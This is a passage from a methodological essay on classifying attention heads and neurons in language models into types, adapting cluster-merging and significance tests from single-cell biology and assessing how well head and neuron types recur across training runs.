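over the genes that differed, and merged the pair if $D$ was below 100. A gene with a p-value of $10^{-20}$ contributes 20, so five such genes are enough to keep two clusters apart. They also merged any two clusters whose cells had a mean co-clustering rate above 0.25.

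The threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to attention heads. Oliver and colleagues started from the 6,000 most variable genes, while a head might have 20 measurements. The sum also depends on sample size. Suppose two candidate types differ by one standard deviation on each of five measurements. With 20 heads of each type, a simple z-test gives about 2.8 points per measurement, or 14 in total, so researchers would merge the types. With 200 heads of each, the same differences give about 23 points per measurement, or 114 in total, so researchers would keep them apart. Anyone who uses this rule has to set the threshold by testing it on well-established types in a sample of similar size.

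Other teams test whether a classifier can tell the clusters apart. Marta Olah, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Single cell RNA sequencing of human microglia uncovers a subset associated with Alzheimer's disease*, studied 16,242 cells from 17 people, nearly all of them microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half of the cells and used it to predict the clusters of the other half. They repeated this 20 times and merged clusters whose lowest accuracy was under 75%. This is stricter than ordinary cross-validation, which would train on 75% or 80% of the cells.

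Using the lowest of 20 results penalizes small groups. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time in the long run, and each test uses 28 heads. About one test in 20 will fall below 75% by chance. If the 20 tests were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one fell that low. Tests on repeated halves of the same data are not independent, so the real risk is probably lower, but researchers with a few dozen heads would do better to use the average.

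A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that two clusters have a gap between them. Marta Olah and colleagues found nine clusters of microglia, and the three largest contained about 84% of the cells. When they classified every cell 100 times, many switched between these three clusters, which they say may reflect a continuum. Accuracy would be more misleading for attention heads, because their measurements contain little noise. A classifier trained on half of the 100 evenly spaced heads that k-means split at a score of 0.5 would put its boundary close to 0.5 and classify nearly all the others correctly. The two clusters would then be accepted as separate types with no gap between them.

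In *Cell type-specific transcriptional programs in mouse prefrontal cortex during adolescence and addiction*, Bhattacherjee, Djekidel and colleagues (2019) used a higher threshold but added a second condition. They merged two clusters if a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, told them apart with less than 90% accuracy and the clusters were more closely connected than 90% of all pairs. They measured connection in a graph that links cells with many neighbours in common. The second condition prevents most pairs from merging. With 20 clusters, only about 19 of the 190 pairs would be eligible.

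Rules can also allow for earlier knowledge. *A harmonized atlas of mouse spinal cord cell types and their spatial organization* (Russ, Patterson Cross et al., 2021) generally merged two clusters if each had fewer than three genes that were more active in it than in the other. But it kept two clusters separate with only five differing genes if one of the five was a classic marker. For attention heads, an established functional test, such as the one for induction on random tokens, could similarly decide close cases. This favours known types, so the record should list the splits that depended on such a test.

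Among the 69 types of nerve cell in the spinal cord atlas, those near the back of the cord separate clearly, while those near the front overlap. Russ and colleagues saw this difference in the clustering, in intact tissue, and in the errors of a neural network trained to classify the cells. They attribute it partly to technical limits and partly to the cells themselves. Types of attention head could easily differ in the same way, so a taxonomy should record how well separated each type is, even if all of them passed the same test.

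### Significance tests for a split

A significance test can check whether two clusters are more distinct than two parts of a single group would be. *MultiK* (Liu, Thennavan and colleagues, 2021) does this with SigClust, whose null model is a single Gaussian. MultiK first clusters random 80% samples of the cells 4,000 times at 40 settings and picks the numbers of clusters that come up often and consistently. It then arranges the clusters in a tree and runs SigClust on each pair. If the p-value is below 0.05, the two clusters count as separate classes. Otherwise they stay in the tree as subclasses.

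Clusters that fail the test are worth keeping, because a failed test is weak evidence against a split and recurrence in other datasets can outweigh it. In the mouse mammary gland, MultiK suggested 8 and 18 as useful numbers of clusters. At 18, it separated B cells from T cells, which are plainly different kinds of white blood cell, but they failed the test and counted only as subclasses. Liu and colleagues then looked for the 18 groups in four other datasets. They found 13 of them in at least three of those datasets, and 6 of the 13 were subclasses.

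Statistical hierarchical clustering, or SHC, runs such a test as it builds the tree. Before joining any two clusters, the algorithm compares the distances between points within each cluster to the distances within the combined group. It then simulates many datasets from a Gaussian distribution based on the clusters, to see how large the contrast would be if there were only one group. A version for single-cell data, sc-SHC, is now used in atlas work, including *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025). *Evolution of the Metazoan Protein Domain Repertoire Revealed by a Birth-Death-Gain Model* (2025) applies SHC beyond cells, to the evolutionary histories of 1,283 protein domain families.

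Sant and colleagues compared their own method, CHOIR, with sc-SHC and 13 others. CHOIR also starts from a tree that is too finely divided and works upwards from the smallest branches. At each fork, it trains random forests to predict which of the two clusters a cell belongs to, then repeats this with shuffled labels. If the real labels are no easier to learn than the shuffled ones, it merges the clusters. On 25 simulated datasets, each containing a single population, only CHOIR, sc-SHC and one other method consistently avoided false splits. But sc-SHC sometimes merged distinct populations. In a mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, only CHOIR separated them all.

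CHOIR's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the results may not carry over to attention heads. Shuffling labels tests only whether a classifier can learn them, and it could easily learn the cut through 100 evenly spaced heads even though they form one continuous group. A null model that assumes one continuous group, as in SigClust and SHC, is safer for heads, but it needs adjusting when measurements are far from Gaussian.

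| Source | Merge two clusters if | Main risk with attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver and colleagues | The summed $-\log_{10}p$ is below 100, or the mean co-clustering rate is above 0.25 | The sum grows with the number of heads and measurements |
| Marta Olah and colleagues | A classifier trained on half the cells falls below 75% in any of 20 tests | Small types fail by chance; slices of a continuum pass |
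| Bhattacherjee and colleagues | The pair is closely connected and a linear classifier separates it with under 90% accuracy | Slices of a continuum pass |
| Russ and colleagues | Each has fewer than three enriched genes and no classic marker separates them | Known types get an advantage |
| Liu and colleagues | SigClust gives a p-value of 0.05 or more (the pair stays in the tree as subclasses) | Real but small differences fail |
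| Sant and colleagues | A classifier learns the real labels no better than shuffled ones | Slices of a continuum pass |

### Double dipping

Many of these rules test whether groups differ using the same data that defined the groups, which statisticians call double dipping. Suppose 100 heads have scores from a single bell curve, with no underlying groups. A researcher splits them at the median, then tests whether the two halves differ. The p-value will be about $10^{-23}$, because the researcher has put all the low scores on one side. If the researcher had five measurements that all closely tracked this score, the negative base-10 logarithms of their p-values would sum to about 115, enough to keep the halves separate under Oliver and colleagues' rule.

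One remedy is to cut the simulated data in the same way as the real data, as SigClust does, so that both benefit equally from the cut. Another is to hold out some data. With gene counts, researchers can randomly divide each cell's count for each gene into two parts, cluster on one part and test on the other. The equivalent for attention heads would be to cluster on half of the text and test on the rest. This protects against groups that exist only because of the choice of text, but not against dividing a continuum into groups, because a head that scores low on one half of the text will almost always score low on the other.

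Researchers can also hold out whole models. They cluster the heads from some training runs and test the split on heads from other runs, so quirks of the first runs can't make the split pass. But the new heads have no labels, and if researchers assign labels using the same measurements they then test, they are double dipping again. They should fix the boundary between the types in advance, use it to label the new heads, and test for a difference on measurements not used in the clustering.

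Sant and colleagues clustered 159,827 human blood cells by gene activity alone, then checked whether neighbouring clusters also differed in any of 228 surface proteins measured on the same cells. If no protein differed, they took this as a sign that the clustering was too fine. Researchers could similarly cluster attention heads by their attention patterns, then check whether neighbouring clusters also differ in what the heads write.

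A proposed split can clearly pass a test on held-out models even if there aren't two separate groups. If what heads write changes gradually with where they attend, a classifier will be able to predict one from the other wherever the boundary is drawn. It seems best to split a type only if the two groups differ in new models on measurements that researchers held back, and the gap between them is one that a single continuous group would be unlikely to produce.

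### An invented example with 28 heads

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers cluster heads from 16 training runs by attention pattern and get two candidate types, A and B. They hold out four more runs, in which the same boundary between the types puts 12 heads in type A and 16 in type B. They train a classifier on the first 16 runs to predict a head's type from what the head writes, and the classifier labels 20 of the 28 held-out heads correctly.

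That is an accuracy of 71%, so the researchers would merge the two types under a 75% rule. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 85%. Always guessing B, the larger type, would score 57%, and a method no better than that would get 20 or more right about 9% of the time. The result is therefore compatible both with no difference between the types and with a difference well above the threshold. The researchers should train more models before deciding. Until then, they can report one type and note the candidate split.

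Doubling the sample would only partly help. If the classifier got 40 of 56 heads right, the interval would be about 59% to 82%, which excludes 57% but still includes 75%. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 71% from 75% would take roughly 500 heads, or about 70 runs at seven heads each, which is realistic only for small models. The interval also treats the heads as independent, but heads from the same run may share peculiarities, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

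Accuracy becomes misleading when one type is much larger than the other. A classifier that always answered "other" would be 98% accurate at telling GPT-2 small's three name movers from the other 141 heads. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracies for the two types, so that guessing scores 50%. If the classifier in the example got 7 of the 12 type A heads and 13 of the 16 type B heads right, its balanced accuracy would be about 70%.

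### Exact and loose induction

Induction heads that match exact tokens could be a separate type from those that match by rhyme, translation or position in a list. In the most detailed evidence on this, Luger and colleagues broke down one head's attention in a poem into contributions from pairs of features learned from the model's activity. In exact induction, the main pair links "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X". In the poem, it linked a vowel sound at the end of a line with a line break that followed a similar sound. The head then copied the line break, as an exact induction head would.

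The two kinds could be merged because they seem to run the same algorithm and differ only in which features they match, with exact matching as the special case where the feature is the token's identity. But they do different things on the same text and tend to sit at different depths, which favors splitting them.

No one has run the tests above on these heads. Luger and colleagues chose a few of them for close study, all from one model, so their sample can't show whether other heads fall between exact and loose matching. To find out, researchers could write texts with exact repeats, rhymes, translated words and parallel lists, and score every induction-like head in several models on each kind of match. If most heads did either exact or loose matching, with few in between, that would support a split. If the scores had no clear gap, exact and loose induction would be two ends of a range.

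For now, it seems reasonable to keep one induction type, with exact and loose matching as provisional subtypes. Rhyme, translation and list position should not each get their own type, because a model may have only one or two heads of each kind, and nobody has shown that the same specialized heads appear in other training runs.

### The answer-selection head

It can be unclear whether one head's behaviours belong to the same type. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues examined it on broad text and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also acted in dialogues and when the model had to classify the sentiment of a text. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

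The evidence for merging these behaviours is better than the evidence for splitting them, because it concerns what the head does with the features. Luger and colleagues took the feature for "correct answer" and looked for others that the head's key weights place close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so their closeness under the key weights suggests that the head treats them as the same thing. In a head with several unrelated functions, by contrast, the features closest to one about years were all about years. The evidence for splitting is that the behaviours use separate features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never appears together with the key feature for sentiment.

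Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they studied only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to check against the rest. They also plotted the head's activity along its main directions of variation and saw one continuous cloud. This is weak evidence for a single behaviour, since separate behaviours can differ in directions the plot leaves out.

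"Answer selection" is therefore too narrow a name for a type, but "copies relevant content" may be too broad, since it would also cover name movers and, on a generous reading, induction heads. A merged type should have a description specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. One test is to have people or a model use the description to predict where a head of that type will attend in new text, and check whether their predictions are more accurate than those based on the descriptions of neighbouring types.

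### Heads selected by different scores

Double dipping also affects types that researchers define by taking the top heads on two different scores. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads. But sets as small as the top 2% should rarely overlap. In a model with 1,000 heads, each set has 20 members, and they would share an average of 0.4 heads if the scores were unrelated. Even two shared heads would be five times that. Since the heads in each set also ranked high on the other score, the small overlap doesn't show that induction heads and function-vector heads are separate types.

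Yin and Steinhardt got better evidence by removing heads. They found that few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This evidence is still not fully independent, because the function-vector score is already higher for heads that affect such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training and change later, which is more consistent with two distinct jobs than with two fixed kinds of head.

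Opiełka and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They selected one set of heads for its causal effect on the model's answers and another for representing a concept the same way when the question's format changes, for example from open-ended to multiple choice. The two sets lie in similar layers but are largely distinct. Again, some separation was likely from the start because the researchers chose the sets by different criteria. The criteria also measure different things, since a head can represent a concept consistently without the model relying on that head for the answer. Before treating the sets as two types, researchers should check whether a classifier can tell them apart in new models using properties other than the selection criteria, such as attention patterns or wiring.

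### Keeping both levels in a tree

With nested types, someone studying how models repeat text can use "induction", while someone studying poetry can use its subtype "loose induction". Each split in the tree needs a record of which tests it passed, so that readers don't mistake a provisional subtype for a well-tested type.

Bhattacherjee and colleagues divided the excitatory nerve cells of the mouse prefrontal cortex into 13 broad clusters and 26 finer ones. They used the finer clusters to compare this region with other parts of the cortex, because earlier researchers had divided those parts about as finely. To measure how gene activity changed during adolescence, they used the broad clusters, which had more cells each and therefore gave more statistical power.

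Splitting a type too far reduces statistical power. If 20 training runs contain 120 induction heads, two subtypes would average 60 heads each, but twelve would average only 10, too few for most of the tests above. Researchers may also spend time explaining differences that are just noise. Merging too much hides real differences. If exact and loose induction shared one entry, and researchers identified its members with the random-token test, they would miss most of the loose matchers and underestimate how much induction the middle layers do. Combining two recorded subtypes later is usually easier than recovering a distinction that nobody recorded, although the fly atlas showed that types can need regrouping, not just merging.

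A tree also allows fairer scoring of mistakes. Wu and Wu (2020), in *Accounting for cell type hierarchy in evaluating single cell RNA-seq clustering*, adapted the Rand index, which is the share of pairs that a clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart, to give partial credit for putting close relatives together. Suppose an exact induction head, a loose induction head and a duplicate-token head are three separate types. One clustering puts the two induction heads together, and another puts the exact induction head with the duplicate-token head. Each gets two of the three pairs right, so both have a Rand index of 0.67. If joining the two induction heads earns 0.8 of a point and joining the exact induction head with the duplicate-token head earns 0.1, the scores become $2.8/3=0.93$ and $2.1/3=0.70$.

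These weights are a matter of judgment. Wu and Wu warn that researchers must choose them independently of the methods they want to compare, or they could keep trying weights until their favourite method won. The same applies to the thresholds for splitting and merging.

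## Checking that types recur across training runs

Once researchers have candidate types, they can check another training run for a close match to a particular head or for any member of a type. These checks can give different results. If run A has two induction heads and run B has one, the type recurs, but one of A's heads has no counterpart of its own. A head can also have a close match in every run without anyone knowing its type. A taxonomy depends mainly on whether types recur, but the most detailed measurements so far are of matches between individual heads.

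### Measuring the stability of individual heads

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 language models in 26 configurations. Of these configurations, 24 are small models that cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers; 8 or 16 heads per layer; MLP layers or none; and Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. They trained each small configuration 50 times from different seeds, on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations are GPT-2 small with each algorithm, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

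They picked one run of each configuration as an anchor and scored each of its heads in four steps:

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt. Compare the head's attention pattern with that of a head in the same layer of the other run, using cosine similarity.
2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
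4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ of anchor $m$, with $N$ runs and a set of prompts $P$, the stability is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{g\,\in\,\text{layer }\ell\text{ of }n}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),A_g(p)\big).$$

Stability was high in early and late layers and lower in between. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network, and deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Longer prompts lowered the stability scores sharply.

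AdamW includes weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.51 in GPT-2 small trained with Adam, and between −0.03 and −0.84 in the eight-layer models. They also list correlations of exactly −1 or 1 for the two-layer models, but these are uninformative because any two points lie on a line. Training with AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and all the models without MLP layers, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text.

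AdamW's weight decay could raise the similarity score between runs just by spreading attention out, even if the runs don't learn more similar heads. Larger query weights tend to make attention sharper, so shrinking them tends to spread it over more tokens. Two heads that each attend to a single token have a similarity of 0 if the tokens differ, while two heads that spread their attention evenly over ten tokens, five of which they share, have a similarity of 0.5. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether AdamW also makes different heads within one run look more alike.

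Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied less across runs than the attention heads that write to it. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to a similar total, which may also explain why runs with different heads behave alike. But they measured the heads with attention similarity and the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. A score of 0.9 on one measure is not equivalent to 0.9 on the other, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

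Bali and colleagues also set each anchor head's output to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. If this is right, a taxonomy that included only stable heads would leave out some of the most important ones. The evidence is weak, though. They call the correlations within layers "small and somewhat noisy", and with eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.71 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

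### Problems with averages and best matches

A head whose best matches in three other runs are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 has a stability of 0.80, the same as a head that matches at 0.80 every time. But the first head appears to be missing from one run, which the average doesn't show. Layer averages have the same problem. A layer at 0.70 might contain eight heads near 0.70, or four at 0.95 and four at 0.45. Researchers should therefore also report the share of runs in which each head's match passes a fixed cutoff.

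Attention sinks cause a more serious error. Imagine two heads that both put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and 0.1 on some other token, but never the same one. Their similarity is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.988.$$

The heads match only on the first token, which is probably the one that matters least. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output when it attends to the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens. Sinks could well have raised Bali and colleagues' scores, because their model configuration adds a beginning-of-text marker before every prompt by default, and such markers are common sinks.

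Researchers can fix this by deleting the first token's column from both patterns before comparing them, which reduces the similarity in this example from 0.988 to 0. It is better not to rescale the remaining rows to sum to one, because a row with only 0.001 of its attention left would then count as much as one where the head was fully active. Researchers can record the share of attention on the first token separately and flag heads with almost no attention on other tokens.

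The best-match score also rises with the number of candidates. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 8 unrelated heads then scores about 0.64 on average, the best of 12 about 0.66, and the best of 16 about 0.68. If a GPT-2 small head can match any of the 144 heads in another run instead of only the 12 in the same layer, its expected score rises from 0.66 to 0.76 by luck alone. Bali and colleagues found slightly higher scores when they searched all layers, which they attribute to the larger pool. The same effect may help explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was a little wider in models with 8 heads per layer than in those with 16.

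Finally, two heads can claim the same partner. Take these similarities between two heads in run A and two in run B:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Both of A's heads match best with B1, so they score 0.95 and 0.90. If each head in B can have only one partner, the pairing with the highest total is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and A2's score falls to 0.70. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best such pairing for any number of heads. Bali and colleagues say their score makes the algorithm unnecessary. This is true for handling the arbitrary order of heads, but their score still counts a shared partner twice. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses the algorithm to align the heads of two transformers. In that paper, four common distance measures, including cosine distance, gave very similar results, while a spectral distance did worse.

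One-to-one matching pairs every head, even with a poor match, so researchers still need a cutoff. Alternatively, they can keep only pairs in which each member is the other's best match. *SharedSAE* (2026) compares these methods on the features of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds. The score was 0.770 for best matches and 0.871 for mutual best matches. The mutual score is higher partly because it leaves out features without a mutual partner, so researchers should report it with the number of features or heads it covers.

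### A baseline for chance

A similarity of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Researchers who study whether different models represent the same inputs in similar ways have worked on this problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes shuffling one model's inputs, so that they no longer correspond to the other model's, and recomputing the similarity many times. If $\tau$ is a high percentile of the shuffled scores, such as the 95th, the calibrated score is

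$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau}\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the score for a perfect match. Any score at or below $\tau$ becomes 0, and a perfect match stays at 1.

When a reported score is the best of many comparisons, each shuffled score must also be the best of the same number of comparisons. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore repeats the search for the best-matching pair of layers within each shuffle. For attention heads, researchers would repeat the search for the best-matching head.

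Researchers can shuffle attention patterns by comparing one head's pattern on a prompt with another head's pattern on a different prompt of the same length. This works for heads that respond to content but fails for positional ones. A previous-token head has nearly the same pattern on every prompt, so its shuffled score is about as high as its real one. Its calibrated score would be close to 0 even if every run had an identical previous-token head. A better baseline for positional heads comes from heads that are not supposed to match. Researchers could take the best match among the other heads in the same run, using the same number of candidates as in the real comparison, though a head with a duplicate in its own run would then look no better than chance.

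Calibration can change which layers look most stable. Suppose a middle-layer head scores 0.80 against a threshold of 0.70, and an early-layer head scores 0.95 against 0.94. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.17, so the middle-layer head now ranks higher. A similar reversal could occur in Bali and colleagues' data, because heads in early layers resemble their neighbours. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibration can reverse the order of comparisons that have different chance levels, and that the calibration procedure itself can make a trend disappear. Its argument is about CKA, whose chance level is highest in layers where activity varies in the most dimensions. It seems safest to publish the raw score and the threshold along with the calibrated score.

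### Counting the members of a type

To test whether a type recurs, researchers can fix its definition, including the cutoffs, apply it to runs they did not use to choose the definition, and count the heads that pass. They don't need to match individual heads across runs.

Trott did something close to this for previous-token heads, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest previous-token score of any head in each run. In every run, this score began rising steeply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. The heads' locations were less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

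Each early checkpoint comes at about twice the training step of the one before, so heads that form several hundred steps apart could seem to appear together. Trott followed only the highest score, so the results show that each run has at least one head with this attention pattern, but not how many. Trott also notes that the study covers only where these heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

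*Start Making Sense(s)* shows the timing in more detail because it covers all 154 available checkpoints of the nine smallest models. In each run, the researchers looked for the head that attends most from an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

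In these sentences, though, the helpful word always comes immediately before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would work just as well. The researchers checked for this in the main version of the model by changing "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched mainly to "of". They did not repeat this check in the nine other runs. The heads they found there may be the ones Trott found, in which case the two studies are not independent evidence that two types recur.

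### The same kinds of head in different numbers

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) counted every head in four runs of a two-layer model with no MLP layers and eight heads per layer:

| Run | Current-token | Previous-token | Induction | Multigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

All four types appear in every run, but in different numbers. A one-to-one comparison of the first two runs would leave a previous-token head and an induction head without good matches, although both types recur. Each run has as many previous-token heads as induction heads, as one might expect if they develop in pairs, but four runs are too few to be confident of this. The recurrence of multigram heads is weak evidence of a real type, because "multigram" was the label for every head that fitted none of the other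 definitions.

The team also tested whether heads of the same type develop alike, using the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Hold the rest of the network fixed, and let $V(t)$ be the volume of settings of one head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{d/2}$ and the coefficient is $d/2$. Directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss add nothing to it. The coefficient is therefore high when a head needs precise settings in many directions.

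Nobody can compute this volume directly for a language model, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues sampled weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and multiplied the average rise in loss by 30. The researchers expect these estimates to rank the heads correctly, though the absolute values may be inaccurate. By the end of training, heads that follow simple rules, such as induction, had low values, while heads that had memorized many common token sequences had high values.

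The team then assigned heads from the other three runs to the clusters of training curves from the original run. Most heads fell into clusters with others of their type. In one run, a previous-token head ended up in the current-token cluster, and in another, the current-token head did not stand out from the rest. This is a useful test because the assigned heads were not used to form the clusters. But the team chose the number of clusters by eye, and with only eight curves per layer, standard measures of cluster quality did not work well.

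*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same architecture and includes three extra training runs. These runs vary both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so researchers can't attribute differences in their results to the starting weights alone.

### How many runs to test

If a type appears in all $n$ test runs, researchers can be 95% confident that it appears in at least $0.05^{1/n}$ of all runs trained in the same way:

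| Test runs, all containing the type | Lower limit on the share of all runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |

The run in which researchers discovered a type does not count as a test of whether it recurs. This leaves only three test runs for clusters found in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' original run, so a type could appear in all three and still be missing from most training runs. Five runs of GPT-2 small are also too few to show that a type is nearly universal. Bali and colleagues' sets of 50 small models would be much better, and their weights are public.

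Results from small models may not apply to larger ones, however. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. These became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Except in the smaller models, they then slowly grew more alike again, and did so faster as model size increased. A type missing from some runs of a small model might therefore appear in every run of a larger one. Because similarity between runs changes during training, researchers should also compare runs at the same checkpoint.

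Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs agreed sooner and more reliably on common tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. Heads and neurons that mainly serve common tokens might therefore recur more reliably too, but nobody has tested this.

### Universal neurons

The matching score that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons avoids some of the problems with the score for heads, because it subtracts a baseline for lucky matches. For neuron $i$ in the first of their five GPT-2 models, this excess correlation is

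$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^m$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^m$ is its correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one of that model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the average concealed missing matches. For neurons above their cutoff of 0.5, a neuron's best correlation in its most similar run was only 0.105 higher, on average, than in its least similar one. Neurons that match well in one run therefore tend to match well in all of them.

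Gurnee and colleagues call the neurons that pass the cutoff universal. They made up about 1.3% of neurons in both GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

They then sorted the universal neurons into families. After inspecting many by hand, they wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which labels tokens by a property, such as whether they contain a digit. A neuron's score on a test is the share of the variance in its activity that the label explains:

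$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2+\beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, $\sigma^2$ is the variance over all tokens, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances over tokens with and without it. If the neuron has one constant value on tokens with the property and another on the rest, the score is 1.

| Family | What the neurons respond to or do |
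|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word; mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | Respond to a single letter, then to tokens that begin with it; found for 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous-token | Respond to the preceding token, for example if it contains a comma |
| Position | Respond to a token's place in the text, whatever the token is |
| Syntax | Respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms |
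| Semantic | Respond to a topic or context, such as medicine or places in Canada |
| Prediction | Raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years |
| Suppression | Lower the logits of such a set |
| Partition | Raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of another |

The first six families describe a neuron's input and the last three describe its output, so one neuron can belong to a family of each kind. Gurnee and colleagues also describe rarer roles. Entropy neurons make the next-token prediction less certain while mostly preserving the ranking of the possible tokens. Attention-deactivation neurons make an attention head attend more to the first token, which effectively turns the head off.

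The researchers drew most of these families from neurons that already had good matches, so it is unsurprising that the families recur. The evidence is better for prediction and suppression neurons, because the researchers measured the output weights of every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models. In each model, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. This is evidence that types of neuron can recur even when individual neurons have no close matches.

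Many universal neurons also have near duplicates in their own model. For example, 105 neurons respond to the beginning-of-text marker. Several of these could share one partner in another run, so the number of universal neurons is not a count of distinct functions. Few universal neurons have nearly identical weights, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that many respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

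Their baseline of random mixtures of a layer's neurons could be stricter, because a mixture is active in a very different way from a single neuron that rarely responds. *SharedSAE* shuffles features only among others that are active about equally often. A similar baseline for neurons would show whether some match well merely because they are active at similar rates.

### Universal neurons during training

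*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* examines five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The table gives the percentage of neurons that count as universal under three cutoffs for excess correlation.

| Training steps | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the growth came before 200,000 steps, whichever cutoff the researchers used. But the first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so we can't tell from this study when universal neurons first appear. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, because the later study used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and counted a neuron as universal if it had a good match in one other run, instead of averaging over four.

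More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. This persistence was consistently above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. The attention heads that Bali and colleagues studied were also least stable in the middle of the network, but they compared heads across runs at the end of training, while persistence measures whether a neuron keeps its matches over time. If exactly 80% of universal neurons had lasted from 100,000 to 300,000 steps, about a third of those at the end would have been new.

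To see whether universal neurons matter, the researchers set these neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, and the neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The paper also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference. That would mean GPT-2 small works almost as well with about 94% of its neurons switched off, which is hard to believe. The method section describes the non-universal neurons as controls, so the researchers may have removed only a sample of them. A fair comparison would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers, matched for how often they are active and how large their output weights are.

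## Matching types across model sizes and architectures

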